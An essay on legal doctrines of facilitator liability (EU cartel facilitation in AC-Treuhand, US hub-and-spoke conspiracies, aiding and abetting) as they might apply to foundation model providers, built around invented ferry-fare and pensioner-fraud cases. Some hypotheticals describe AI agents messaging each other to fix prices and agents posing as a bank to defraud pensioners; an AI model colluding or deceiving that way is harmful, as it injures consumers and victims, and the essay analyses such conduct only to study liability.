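# Facilitator liability doctrines and their fit for foundation model providers

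## Facilitators, foundation model providers and joint harm

A facilitator is a party that helps others commit a wrong without committing the final act itself. Examples include a consultant who keeps a cartel's records and a banker who knowingly moves a swindler's money. Mason's *Civil Liability for Aiding and Abetting* traces the idea of holding facilitators responsible to the sixth-century emperor Justinian, who wrote criminal liability for aiding into Roman law. Its modern forms include the European rules on firms that help cartels, the American law of hub-and-spoke conspiracies (agreements among competitors that a common partner arranges) and the law of aiding and abetting.

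A foundation model provider is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model and supplies it to others, either through a hosted service or by releasing its weights, the learned numbers that let others run the model on their own computers. Customers use these models to power AI agents, systems that take actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. When many agents running on one model cause harm together, by fixing prices or running a fraud, the provider has supplied something they all needed. Whether that makes the provider a facilitator depends on legal distinctions that are much older than these models.

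### Facilitators and their neighbours

If a salesman sells worthless shares to a widow, he is the primary wrongdoer, because he commits the fraud himself. His business partner, who worked out the scheme with him and never met her, is a co-conspirator, because he agreed to it. An outside accountant deceives nobody in person, but he compiles the sales documents and delivers them after a company officer has told him that they contain lies. In Mason's view he probably only aids and abets, which makes him a facilitator.

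The brokerage that employs the salesman may also have to pay, even if its directors knew nothing, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of the job. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a study of agents that run on large language models (LLMs), that vicarious liability depends on control. Courts look at the contract and at how far one party directs the other, and hiring an independent contractor does not create this liability. Finally, some firm may have sold the salesman a list of widows' telephone numbers without asking who he was. If that careless supplier is liable at all, it is for breaching its own general duty of care.

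The line between co-conspirator and facilitator is the hardest to draw. Mason quotes a US appeals court that described conspiracy as "concerted action by agreement" and aiding as "concerted action by substantial assistance", and illustrates the difference with baseball. A pitcher who strikes out a batter using a plan made with the manager has conspired with the manager. Fans who heckle the batter help the pitcher but have no agreement with him. A person can also help a conspiracy form without joining it. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* gives the example of a go-between who helps potential conspirators reach an agreement by carrying messages among them. The jury must still find that the go-between knowingly acted to make the venture succeed.

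Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Most of it is derivative, meaning that it exists only if someone else has committed a wrong. In most US states, a victim who sues an accountant for aiding a fraud must first prove the fraud. The US Supreme Court applied the same condition in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit against social media companies over an attack by the Islamic State. According to the law firm Akerman's summary of the ruling, tort law imposes liability only when someone commits an actual tort. Copyright has a similar doctrine, contributory infringement, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes as a rule that sometimes makes one party responsible for another's copying. The liability of a careless seller of telephone numbers is different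 because it rests on the seller's own fault.

The derivative condition is hard to apply when software takes the harmful steps. Gabison and Xian report that attempts to treat an AI system as a distinct legal entity have failed so far, and they expect this to continue. A claimant who relies on derivative liability therefore has to show that a person or company behind the agents committed the wrong.

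### The ladder of mental states

A helper's liability also depends on what the helper knew and wanted. American criminal lawyers rank four mental states, usually as defined in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. The mental states are listed below from most to least blameworthy.

Purpose means that the harm is the person's conscious object. A driver steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him.

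A person acts with knowledge when he is practically certain the harm will follow, whether or not he wants it, as when a getaway driver sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when a driver who is late for work sees the light turn red outside a school and accelerates.

A person is negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not, as when a driver looking for a song on the radio doesn't notice a traffic light.

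Justice Elena Kagan's examples of the hated neighbour and the getaway driver in *Borden v. United States* (2021), reproduced by FindLaw, involve drivers who do the harm themselves. For a facilitator, the question is what the helper knew or wanted about someone else's wrong. A clerk who rents a van to robbers for a share of the takings acts with purpose. A clerk who charges the ordinary price after the customer describes the robbery acts with knowledge. A clerk who sees masks and crowbars and decides not to think about them is reckless, and one who fails to notice what any sensible clerk would have noticed is negligent. Someone who unwittingly holds the door for a bank robber, an example Mason mentions, is less culpable than any of these clerks.

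The *Model Penal Code* defines a person to include, where relevant, a corporation, so its rule on knowledge can apply to companies. Under that rule, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. Civil judges use the Code's four terms more loosely than its drafters did, and European competition lawyers have their own vocabulary, but the four terms still provide a common scale for comparing doctrines that require claimants to prove very different things.

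### From provider to deployer to agent

The deployer, the person or firm that uses an agent built on the model for its own ends, stands between the provider and the agent. There are often other firms between them too. Gabison and Xian describe a market in which software companies obtain a model from a provider, build agents on it and sell those agents as a service, sometimes on a platform where agents from different sellers work together. A provider can also fill several of these roles at once. OpenAI, which trains the GPT models, released its own agent, Operator, in January 2025 (Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

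*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. To be included, an agent had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level objective through at least three tool uses of its own, change things in its environment as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions. The paper warns that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation, which is relevant here because the mental states on the ladder belong to people and companies. Nearly all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The index leaves out agents that do only one kind of job, which would exclude a dedicated fare-setting tool, so it does not measure the whole market. Still, it suggests that competitors who each choose an agent separately could easily end up with the same underlying model.

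A provider that hosts its model can exercise control at several stages, starting with training. Before any deployer is involved, the provider chooses the data and shapes how the model responds, so a change at this stage can affect every agent that runs on the model. The model also learns to refuse certain requests during training, and providers may add separate filters that block requests or answers. Whether the model refuses depends on how much the request reveals. It might decline to help "agree fares with our rivals" but comply with "find the fare that earns most this weekend".

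Customers accept a provider's usage rules when they open an account, and these rules typically forbid fraud and other crimes. The rules give the provider a contractual ground for acting against misuse, though they cannot physically prevent it. Providers learn of misuse largely through monitoring. Each instruction to a hosted model, and each reply, passes through computers that the provider controls or rents, where automated checks can flag suspicious traffic for staff to read. Kolt points out that developers can also see the intermediate reasoning that an agent writes out before it acts, though this text may not reflect how the agent really operates.

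Even so, the provider cannot see everything. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no record of their traffic. When two agents exchange messages, the provider may not know which company deployed the other agent, particularly if that agent runs on a different firm's model. As Kolt says, monitoring by itself identifies problems but does not prevent them. To stop a customer altogether, the provider has to close the account, and a determined customer may open another under a new name. The deployer also has control throughout, since it sets the agent's goal, supplies the tools and data, and can switch the agent off.

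Releasing the weights removes most of this control. The provider still controls training up to release, and downloaded copies keep the refusals it trained in, but a deployer with modest skill can remove those refusals with further training. Usage rules remain as licence terms, but the provider has little means of checking compliance. It sees no traffic, has no accounts to close, and cannot recall copies already in circulation. If another company hosts the released model for paying customers, that company can monitor use and close accounts, but the firm that trained the model cannot.

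*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Stanford report that gave these models their name, listed how the liability of users, providers and application developers interacts as an open question. Four years later, Kolt still described allocating liability among them as a thorny problem, an example of what ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one person responsible.

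Joint harm makes liability harder to allocate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions and interact, either by communicating or by changing an environment they share. It argues mainly that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that nobody can predict their combined behaviour by examining each agent alone. The paper describes threats that are possible but not yet widely seen in practice, and it does not measure how often the harm occurs. A provider that checks one request from one account may find nothing wrong, even when that request is part of a harmful whole.

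### The ferry case

Two invented cases allow a direct comparison of the doctrines. In the ferry case, which has five versions, twelve ferry companies let AI agents set their fares, and ten of the agents run on one provider's model.

In version A, people at the companies have agreed to fix fares, and the agents carry out the agreement, a job that clerks with a shared price list could have done.

In version B, the agents message one another and settle on common fares, though no company has agreed to anything. Experimenters have already produced this kind of conduct in simulated markets. The managers may first learn of the messages when a passenger complains.

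In version C, the agents never communicate, yet all arrive at the same high fares. Each agent may be responding to the others' published fares, which economists call tacit collusion when it keeps prices high without any agreement. Alternatively, the ten agents may arrive at similar fares because they use the same model and have similar data and goals.

In version D, the agents message one another and settle on common fares, as in version B, and the ferry companies' conduct is the same. The difference is that the provider now has a record that its monitoring flagged the messages, and it continues the service.

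In version E, the provider sells the companies a product made for setting fares. The product pools their confidential data, so each company's fare draws on information that its rivals would not have shared with it.

### The fraud case

In the fraud case, a gang runs two hundred agents from many accounts on one model to defraud pensioners. Some agents might list targets while others pose as a bank's security department and tell pensioners where to move their savings. A request to draft a polite message about a suspicious payment looks much like one a real bank would make, and the gang can spread its traffic across accounts so that none stands out.

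The gang is clearly the primary wrongdoer in this case, because it intends the fraud and its members would be guilty of it if they had made every call themselves. It is uncertain what the provider knew about the accounts and what it did once it knew.

### Why a victim might sue the provider

The most obvious reason is money, since the gang may be abroad, unidentified or without assets, while the provider is a company that can be found and has assets. Mason describes the same pattern in the corporate frauds of the early 2000s, when the company at the centre went bankrupt and investors turned to its auditors, bankers and lawyers, who were often the only solvent parties among those responsible. A successful claim can be worth a great deal because courts treat someone who aids a fraud as just as responsible in civil law as the people who committed it.

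Passengers in the ferry case have solvent companies to sue, so their reasons for suing the provider differ. In versions B and C, every manager can truthfully deny having agreed to anything and may blame the software. The provider is the only party connected to ten of the twelve agents, and in version B its records may contain the messages. A passenger also might not have to work out how much each company or agent contributed. Gabison and Xian explain that judges fall back on joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes of a harm. Each liable party then owes the whole loss, and the victim can sue any one of them.

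A victim can also argue that the provider was well placed to prevent the harm. Kolt proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it, which would direct attention to a hosted provider that could change the model or close the accounts. Gabison and Xian present the provider's view that it cannot anticipate how customers will use its model and does not want to carry a risk it cannot measure. They suggest that providers and users apportion that risk by contract. Such a contract can settle how the provider and a ferry company finally divide the cost, but the passenger never signed it and can ordinarily sue either of them.

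Uncertainty about the law also gives claimants some leverage. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), which ended private suits for aiding and abetting under the main US securities fraud provision, the Supreme Court observed that firms facing unclear rules on secondary liability may give up substantial defences and settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The Court saw this as a drawback because the firms might pass the expense on to their clients, and through them to the investors Congress had meant to protect.

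## Cartel facilitators in European competition law

European Union enforcers reach those who help a cartel through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the same provision that bans the cartel itself, as EU law has no separate offence of helping one. Article 101 prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. An undertaking is, roughly, any business. In a concerted practice, undertakings knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. The European Commission can fine an undertaking up to ten per cent of its annual turnover for breaching Article 101.

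If twelve ferry companies agree on fares, Article 101 TFEU clearly applies to them. It was unclear whether the article also covers a firm that helps them but runs no ferries until the EU courts ruled on two sets of fines challenged by AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy. AC-Treuhand managed trade associations and compiled market statistics, and some of its clients ran cartels. The judgments refer to Article 81 EC, the provision's number until 2009.

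### AC-Treuhand's clients

In 1971 three producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in the plastics and rubber industries, signed a written agreement to preserve their market shares and coordinate price increases. A Swiss company, Fides, handled much of the administration until the consultancy AC-Treuhand took over in 1993. *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), a judgment of the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, describes what the consultancy did. AC-Treuhand hid two producers' originals of the cartel agreements on its premises. Until at least 1995 or 1996 it calculated how far each producer's market share had deviated from the agreed quota and passed on the results. It organised and partly attended five meetings with anticompetitive content, and attended a sixth, in Amersfoort, to prepare a proposal on quotas. It reimbursed the producers' representatives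 for their travel so that the trips left no trace in the producers' books.

AC-Treuhand described this as clerical work. It said that it had booked rooms, welcomed guests and taken minutes of the official part of the meetings, and that its statistics were lawful summaries of past sales. It accused AKZO, the producer that had reported the cartel to the Commission to gain immunity, of exaggerating the consultancy's role to play down its own. The judges left most of these disputes unresolved because the facts that AC-Treuhand admitted were enough to decide the case. The Commission had fined AC-Treuhand only EUR 1,000, citing the novelty of its policy, but warned in its press release that anyone who organised or facilitated a cartel should from then on fear very heavy sanctions.

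Larger fines followed in 2009, when the Commission penalised two cartels in heat stabilisers, additives that help PVC withstand heat. The producers had fixed prices, shared out sales quotas and customers, and exchanged sensitive commercial information. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the consultancy AC-Treuhand organised meetings and took an active part in them, collected sales data and supplied it to the producers, offered to moderate when they disagreed, and encouraged them to compromise. The producers paid it for these services. The Commission fined it EUR 174,000 for each cartel.

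Cartel members have a practical reason to hire an outsider to police the cartel. A member who polices the others risks being labelled a ringleader, and a ringleader cannot get immunity by confessing (Busscher, Herz and Vedder, *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever*). The same paper puts the total fines in the heat stabilisers case at EUR 173 million, and AC-Treuhand's two fines equal about 0.2 per cent of that.

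The consultancy AC-Treuhand argued that its fine was too high. The Commission normally starts from a firm's sales in the cartelised market, but AC-Treuhand sold no heat stabilisers, so it wanted the Commission to use its consultancy fees instead. The Court of Justice rejected this argument because the fees, though a rough measure of what the firm had earned, reflected neither the economic importance of the cartels nor the extent of its participation. The Commission could therefore set a lump sum.

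### How the ban reaches a firm outside the market

AC-Treuhand mainly argued that a cartel consists of firms giving up their freedom to compete. A producer that joins promises not to undercut the others, but a consultancy has no chemical prices to restrict. AC-Treuhand did not operate in the producers' market, in a neighbouring one, or anywhere along their supply chain. It said that it was at most an accomplice, and that EU law provided no penalty for accomplices.

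The Court of Justice replied that nothing in the wording of the article limits the ban to firms active in the affected market. An agreement requires two or more parties to share an intention, and its form does not matter. The Court had also long applied the ban to vertical agreements, such as those between a manufacturer and its distributors, where the parties operate at different levels of the supply chain and the terms may restrict only one of them. Finally, it reasoned that AC-Treuhand's reading would undermine the article's purpose, because the authorities could not stop a firm from actively contributing to a restriction of competition simply because it did business in another market. The Commission had warned the lower court that competitors would then engage "specialists in the provision of collusive services" to organise and conceal their cartels.

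On this reading, a facilitator commits the infringement alongside the competitors. The lower court called AC-Treuhand a co-perpetrator, so its liability was not secondary in the strict sense. That liability still depended on the conduct of others, because the Commission had to prove that a cartel existed before it could prove that the consultancy had taken part.

### What the Commission must prove

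The Commission has to show that the firm intended to contribute, by its own conduct, to the common objectives of all the participants. Busscher and colleagues object that AC-Treuhand did not share those objectives, because it wanted to maximise its consultancy profits, not to raise the price of heat stabilisers. The Court did not discuss this point, but its reasoning suggests an answer. It found that the very purpose of AC-Treuhand's service contracts was to achieve the cartels' aims, and that the firm acted in full knowledge of the facts. Similarly, a bookkeeper who cares only about his wages still intends to help a cartel if he knowingly keeps its books.

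The firm must also have known what the other participants were planning or doing, or have been reasonably able to foresee it and prepared to take the risk. The second possibility depends both on what a firm in that position could have foreseen and on the firm's actual attitude, and it resembles recklessness in American law. It can replace knowledge, but the Commission must still prove that the firm intended to contribute. AC-Treuhand kept the peroxide producers' agreements hidden on its premises, so its case did not test how little an outside helper can know and still be liable. When the Court of First Instance extended the rules on cartel members to outsiders, it had in mind firms whose business and professional expertise mean that they cannot fail to see that the conduct is anticompetitive. That description fits a cartel's secretary much better than a supplier of general-purpose software.

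The size of the contribution matters less. The lower court held that even a subordinate or passive role can be enough for liability, and that a small role should only reduce the fine. AC-Treuhand argued unsuccessfully that any other consultancy could have done the same work. In 2015 the Court of Justice described AC-Treuhand's role as essential and directly linked to negotiating the cartels and monitoring compliance. It rejected the suggestion that the firm had provided "mere peripheral services", but did not explain what would count as peripheral.

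Busscher and colleagues explore the limits of facilitator liability by asking whether a firm would be liable if it only aggregated data or only provided a meeting place, and whether lawyers facilitate a cartel if its members learn better methods from the lawyers' compliance course. They also jokingly ask whether a fellow blogger should advise his hotel-owning parents to make guests declare that they will hold no cartel meetings in the rooms. Under the Court's test, a hotelier who knew nothing of the cartel would not be liable, but one who overheard last year's meeting and takes the booking again is more at risk of liability. A model provider is in roughly the same position as the second hotelier once its monitoring has flagged a group of customers.

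EU courts also treat a company as a cartel participant if it attends a meeting where competitors agree on prices and neither publicly distances itself from the agreement nor reports it to the authorities. They reason that the company's tacit approval encourages the others to continue and makes the cartel harder to discover.

### Wahl's objection

In May 2015, five months before the judgment, Advocate General Nils Wahl had advised the Court of Justice to rule for AC-Treuhand. Advocates general are independent members of the Court who propose how the judges should decide a case. According to Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues Opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* (2015), he reasoned that Article 101 targets firms that agree to stop exerting competitive pressure on one another. AC-Treuhand had never exerted such pressure on the chemical producers, so it had none to give up. Its contracts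 were for services and contained no anticompetitive promises. Even if its help made the cartel work better, the effect on competition came entirely from the producers' behaviour. Wahl feared that if the Court punished conduct that did not itself restrict competition, strategic advice and economic expertise could become punishable too.

He also rejected the idea that AC-Treuhand could be fined as an accomplice, because complicity is a concept from criminal law and EU competition fines are administrative. In his view, only the EU's legislature could create a penalty for accomplices. He pointed to the United Kingdom, which had given accomplices in antitrust violations a specific legal status, as Steptoe's *Facilitating conduct* (2015) notes.

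Busscher and colleagues criticise the judges for not mentioning Wahl's opinion in their reasoning, but the judges did answer its substance when they held that an agreement does not require every party to restrict its own freedom in the same market. *Two important Opinions* (2015), on the blog Chillin'Competition, had already questioned one of Wahl's premises. He feared that fining facilitators would make it unnecessary to define the relevant market, but enforcers already treat market definition as unnecessary in cartel cases.

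The Court's effectiveness argument is easier to criticize. Busscher and colleagues point out that the Commission could still have fined every producer without holding AC-Treuhand liable, and that the legislature could have banned facilitation if it saw a gap. They concede that the ruling has one practical benefit, since a facilitator who fears a fine has a reason to report the cartel.

Wahl's approach would have given a model provider a complete defence in the ferry case, because a company that sells no ferry tickets puts no competitive pressure on ferry companies. That defence has not been available since 2015, so the provider would have to argue about what it knew and intended.

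### Could AC-Treuhand have known?

AC-Treuhand also argued that it had no warning it could be liable. EU law accepts the principle that there can be no crime or punishment without a law that defines it, and no EU court had ruled on a consultancy's liability while the cartels were operating. The consultancy added that since 1983 the Commission had several times fined a cartel's members but not its consultants, for example in the steel rolls and cartonboard cases. The heat stabiliser cartels had ended in 2000, three years before the Commission first fined AC-Treuhand over the peroxides cartel.

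The Court of Justice replied that judges may clarify a rule case by case if the result was reasonably foreseeable at the time. What is foreseeable depends partly on whom the rule addresses, and professionals must take special care in assessing the risks of their business, with legal advice if necessary. Judges had interpreted "agreement" and "concerted practice" so broadly that AC-Treuhand should have expected its conduct to fall within them. The Court also cited a 1980 Commission decision that found a consultancy had infringed the article by helping to implement a cartel in Italian cast glass.

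Busscher and colleagues find this unconvincing because all the cases the Court cited involved members of cartels. Their criticism has force for AC-Treuhand, where the best precedent for liability was a single decision more than a decade old. A model provider could complain instead that a judgment about a cartel's secretary gives no warning to a company selling general-purpose software. The Court's remark about legal advice makes that argument difficult, because law firms have been publishing warnings to software companies about this liability since at least 2019.

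### When a company answers for its service provider

In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice considered whether a company is liable for a service provider's conduct that it neither authorised nor knew about, according to Steptoe. Three food suppliers had bid for contracts to feed Latvian kindergartens, using the same legal advisers, who coordinated the prices in their bids. The Latvian competition authority fined all three, as Mondaq reports. One supplier said it knew nothing of what the advisers had done, and a Latvian court annulled the decision against it before the case reached the Court of Justice.

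The judges distinguished employees from independent service providers and held that a company is not automatically liable for the latter. According to Global Compliance News (2016), it is liable in three situations: it directed or controlled the provider; it knew of the anticompetitive aim and intended to contribute to it by its own conduct; or it could reasonably have foreseen what its competitors and the provider would do and accepted the risk. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells finds the third situation the least satisfactory part of the test. On control, Bristows explains that a provider may be independent in name only, with so little say over its own affairs that it is effectively an employee.

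A model provider can facilitate a cartel only if one exists. When AI agents do the coordinating, whether a cartel exists depends on whether the ferry companies are responsible for what the agents do, which is why *VM Remonts* matters to the provider. An agent runs no business of its own, so it is not a service provider in the sense of that case, although a vendor that operates agents for a ferry company could be. A company can also be drawn into a cartel through its own knowledge of a shared system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* explains that the Court allowed a presumption of participation against travel agencies that knew of a message capping discounts on their booking platform.

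### From repricing software to AI models

A British case shows how a software supplier can come close to a fine. Trod and GB eye sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK website and agreed not to undercut each other. They first tried to do this by hand. GB eye then used an outside developer's repricing software, configured to carry out the agreement, and Trod followed with pricing software of its own. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, while GB eye received immunity for reporting the arrangement. The law firm CMS says in *AI* (2019) that the developer may have been involved in discussions about the sellers' underlying goals. The CMA did not rule out that the developer had committed an offence, but decided a separate investigation was not a priority.

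CMS drew a test for software developers from this. An authority would have to show that the developer knew of the arrangement or should have foreseen it, that its software contributed more than a peripheral service, and that it intended to contribute or accepted a risk that it should have foreseen. CMS thinks the contribution is easy to prove if the cartel works through the software. It advises developers to watch for instructions from two or more competitors at once, or a request to liaise with a developer who works for a rival.

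Lawyers at DLA Piper, in *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026), apply similar reasoning to providers of generative AI. If competitors use a system to coordinate prices, divide markets or exchange sensitive information, they argue, the provider could count as a facilitator. They accept that awareness is hard to prove and list four signs of it:

- The provider markets its tool as capable of anticompetitive use, for example by telling traders that it will achieve a significant price increase in a market.
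- Its licence agreements reveal an anticompetitive purpose, as when it licenses a tool to direct competitors so that they can coordinate in secret.
- It receives complaints about anticompetitive conduct, from inside or outside the company, and does not act on them.
- Its internal documents show that it knew of the risk of misuse and failed to take appropriate steps.

These signs carry different weight under the Court's test. A licence written for secret coordination is equivalent to AC-Treuhand's service contract and proves both intention and knowledge. Ignored complaints can prove that the provider knew about particular customers, but the Commission would still have to show that the provider meant to help them. Internal documents about misuse in general are weaker evidence still. DLA Piper notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already prompts providers to document whether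 a model tends to collude with other AI systems. A careful provider will therefore have such documents, and it would be odd if writing them made the provider party to a cartel it did not know about.

DLA Piper's lawyers also say that a provider could be liable if it "should reasonably be aware" of the use. This goes further than the Court of Justice's test, because it would cover a provider that negligently failed to notice a cartel. The Court requires an intention to contribute and, where actual knowledge is missing, both foreseeability and a willingness to take the risk. The EU's regulation on fines lets the Commission penalise infringements committed "intentionally or negligently", but that wording applies only to firms that have infringed the article, and the Court's test determines whether a helper has done so.

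### The ferry companies

In version A the ferry companies' own staff fixed the fares, so a cartel exists, and the provider contributed to it through the agents. The provider would gain little by arguing that clerks with a price list could have done the same job, since AC-Treuhand's argument that others could have replaced it failed. The provider is not liable because it did not know about the agreement and did not intend to help it. The Court's test concerns the conduct of the other participants in a shared plan. The Commission could not meet it by arguing that a provider with thousands of business customers can foresee that some of them will fix prices, because that general expectation does not amount to foreseeing any particular plan.

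A software firm that built the agents to the ferry companies' instructions would face a greater risk of liability. If staff at several companies told it to load the same fares, it would know that the companies were fixing prices, as the developer in the posters case may have. The company that trained the underlying model would usually know none of this, and if it had released the weights, it would have no traffic to check for signs of collusion.

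Version D is much closer, because the provider kept the service running after its monitoring had flagged the agents' messages. If the flag gave the provider knowledge, the Commission would argue under the rule on silent participants that the provider tacitly approved of the collusion by neither cutting off the agents nor reporting them. The provider would answer that judges developed that rule for firms that attended cartel meetings, and that it gave the ferry companies the same service as everyone else. Unlike the provider's service, AC-Treuhand's services existed to make the cartels work.

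The provider's answer seems the better one if the record shows a single alert that nobody acted on for a week. It would be harder to defend if staff had read and understood the messages and kept the accounts open for months because ferry companies were good customers. The Commission could then plausibly infer that the provider had chosen to help. But version D has a further difficulty, because no ferry company has agreed to anything. Unless Article 101 makes the companies responsible for what their agents arranged, there are no participants whose common objectives the provider could have intended to serve.

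The provider is most exposed in version E, because its fare-setting product pools the companies' confidential data. AC-Treuhand also collected data from competitors and supplied it to them, and exchanging sensitive information was one of the cartels' aims. Because the provider designed the pooling, it cannot claim that it was unaware of it or describe the product as a general service that some customers misused.

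The provider's best defence would be that its product only summarises the market, as AC-Treuhand said of its peroxide statistics. The consultancy said those statistics covered past sales volumes and named no customers or prices. A product that uses one ferry company's confidential data to recommend a rival's fare for next weekend does much more than summarise the market. The Commission would still need to show that the ferry companies knew about the pooling, or foresaw it and accepted the risk, because a provider cannot form a cartel with customers who are unaware of it.

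If the Commission succeeded, it would probably set a lump sum again, since the provider has no ferry sales on which to base a fine. The ceiling would be ten per cent of the provider's total turnover, which for a large AI company is far more than EUR 174,000. The passengers would receive none of the fine and would have to bring their own claims for damages. Busscher and colleagues call the problems of causation in such claims against facilitators a Pandora's box and do not examine them.

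## Hub-and-spoke conspiracies and shared pricing software

The United States has no separate antitrust offence of helping a cartel. Prosecutors and private claimants pursue helpers under the provision that bans the cartel itself, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which covers every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Judges have long confined it to unreasonable restraints. It also requires an agreement, so a ferry company that raises its fares after seeing its rivals raise theirs does not violate it by doing so.

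Whether an agreement is horizontal, meaning between competitors, or vertical often determines the outcome of a case. Horizontal price-fixing is illegal per se, meaning that courts do not ask whether it caused harm or served a useful purpose. Judges examine most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition in a particular market against the benefits. Those cases are slow and expensive, and claimants seldom win them. A software vendor does not compete with its customers, so its individual contracts with them escape the per se rule. The vendor loses that protection if the customers use the contracts to agree with each other on prices.

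### The wheel and its rim

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the hub is the competitors' common partner, the spokes are the competitors, and the rim is the agreement among the competitors. The image owes much to *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). A broker named Simon Brown had lied on applications to get government-insured loans for many borrowers, and prosecutors charged everyone with a single conspiracy. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions. Most of the borrowers had no connection beyond using the same broker, so the evidence showed eight or more small conspiracies instead of one.

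In price-fixing, the rim (the agreement among the competitors) matters because it changes what each competitor stands to lose by charging more. Suppose a wholesaler advises ten cafés on one street to charge £4 for a coffee. A café that follows the advice may lose its customers to a neighbour charging £3, so the ten supply contracts leave the cafés competing as hard as before. If each café promises to charge £4 provided the other nine do, they no longer need to worry about being undercut by each other.

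A hub-and-spoke arrangement can in principle break the law even without a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that a set of purely vertical agreements may unreasonably restrain trade. A claimant would have to prove this under the rule of reason and identify a restraint in the contracts themselves, but the wholesaler's contracts with the cafés contain none.

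### How courts infer a rim

Conspirators rarely write down the rim, the agreement among the competitors themselves, so judges usually have to infer it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). On 11 July 1934, the manager of Interstate, a Texas cinema chain, wrote to eight film distributors, and every copy of the letter named all eight as addressees. Interstate wanted the distributors to impose two conditions on cinemas that showed a film after its first run. These cinemas would have to charge adults at least 25 cents in the evening, when most charged 15 cents or less, and could never show one of Interstate's top films in a double bill. Interstate had bargaining power because it paid more than 74 per cent of the licence fees that the distributors collected from cinemas in its territory.

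The Court inferred that the distributors had acted together, although nobody proved that they had discussed the letter with one another. A distributor that forced up ticket prices alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business to the other seven, and each could see from the address line that the others had the same proposal. The distributors also failed to call the witnesses who could best have denied an agreement, and the Court counted that against them. It added that competitors form an unlawful conspiracy if, "knowing that concerted action is contemplated", they accept an invitation to take part in a plan that will necessarily restrain trade.

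Justice Owen Roberts, writing for the three dissenters, argued that knowing the rivals' terms merely told each distributor what it had to match to keep Interstate's business. His objection is serious because a firm that learns what its rivals are doing may respond as a competitor or as a conspirator, and its conduct can look the same either way. Later courts have mainly dealt with this by asking whether the conduct would have made commercial sense for a firm acting alone.

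Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States in the early 1990s. Its mark-up averaged 30 per cent, while warehouse clubs such as Costco took about 9 per cent. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000), the retailer persuaded about ten manufacturers to sell the clubs only special items and bundles, so that shoppers could not compare prices. The manufacturers had wanted to sell more through the clubs and depend less on Toys "R" Us, and each feared that a rival would pick up any sales it gave up.

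Toys "R" Us solved this problem by carrying assurances between the manufacturers. One of its executives testified that he had passed along the message "I'll stop if they stop," and people at Mattel and Hasbro confirmed that they had agreed because their competitors were agreeing too. Toys "R" Us then handled complaints about manufacturers that broke the agreement. The court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding of a horizontal boycott, but it was reviewing that finding under a lenient standard and conceded that reasonable people could differ on the facts. One of the commissioners had found too little evidence of an agreement among the manufacturers.

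In 2009 publishers had a similar problem with Amazon, which was selling many new e-books for $9.99. A Penguin strategy report concluded that no publisher could respond effectively alone. Apple, which wanted to open an e-book shop on its new iPad, signed up five of the six largest publishers within two months. As the Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple, Inc* (2015) explains, Apple's contracts let the publishers set their own prices, up to caps as high as $19.99, but paid them less per e-book than Amazon did. Accepting less made sense only if the publishers could together make Amazon give up its $9.99 price. Within months of the shop's opening, all five had taken control of pricing from Amazon, and they raised prices on many of their e-books.

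Apple sold books but did not publish them. The court still held it to the per se rule, because the rule depends on the nature of the restraint rather than the identity of each party to it. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, agreed that Apple had organised the publishers' conspiracy but would have excused Apple because the conspiracy helped it enter a market that Amazon dominated.

Interstate, Toys "R" Us and Apple each wanted the competitors to agree, because the agreement protected their own sales or opened a new market to them. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model earns its fee whether or not its customers collude. A judge would still need evidence that the company had joined its customers' plan, but could not rely on the motive that helped to show these three hubs were liable.

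### A message on a booking system

In Europe, the closest case is *Eturas* (C-74/14), which the Court of Justice decided in 2016. Eturas ran a booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies built into their own websites. On 27 August 2009, the system's administrator sent the agencies a message through its internal mail announcing a 3 per cent cap on online discounts. The administrator said the cap would preserve commissions and normalise competition. The software then reduced larger discounts automatically, and agencies had to take extra technical steps to offer more.

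The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and thirty agencies, several of which said they had never read the message. The Court of Justice held that, given the presumption of innocence, sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew its contents. It could support a finding of knowledge only alongside other objective and consistent evidence, and agencies had to have a fair chance to rebut that finding, for example by showing that they had not received the message or had opened it only later.

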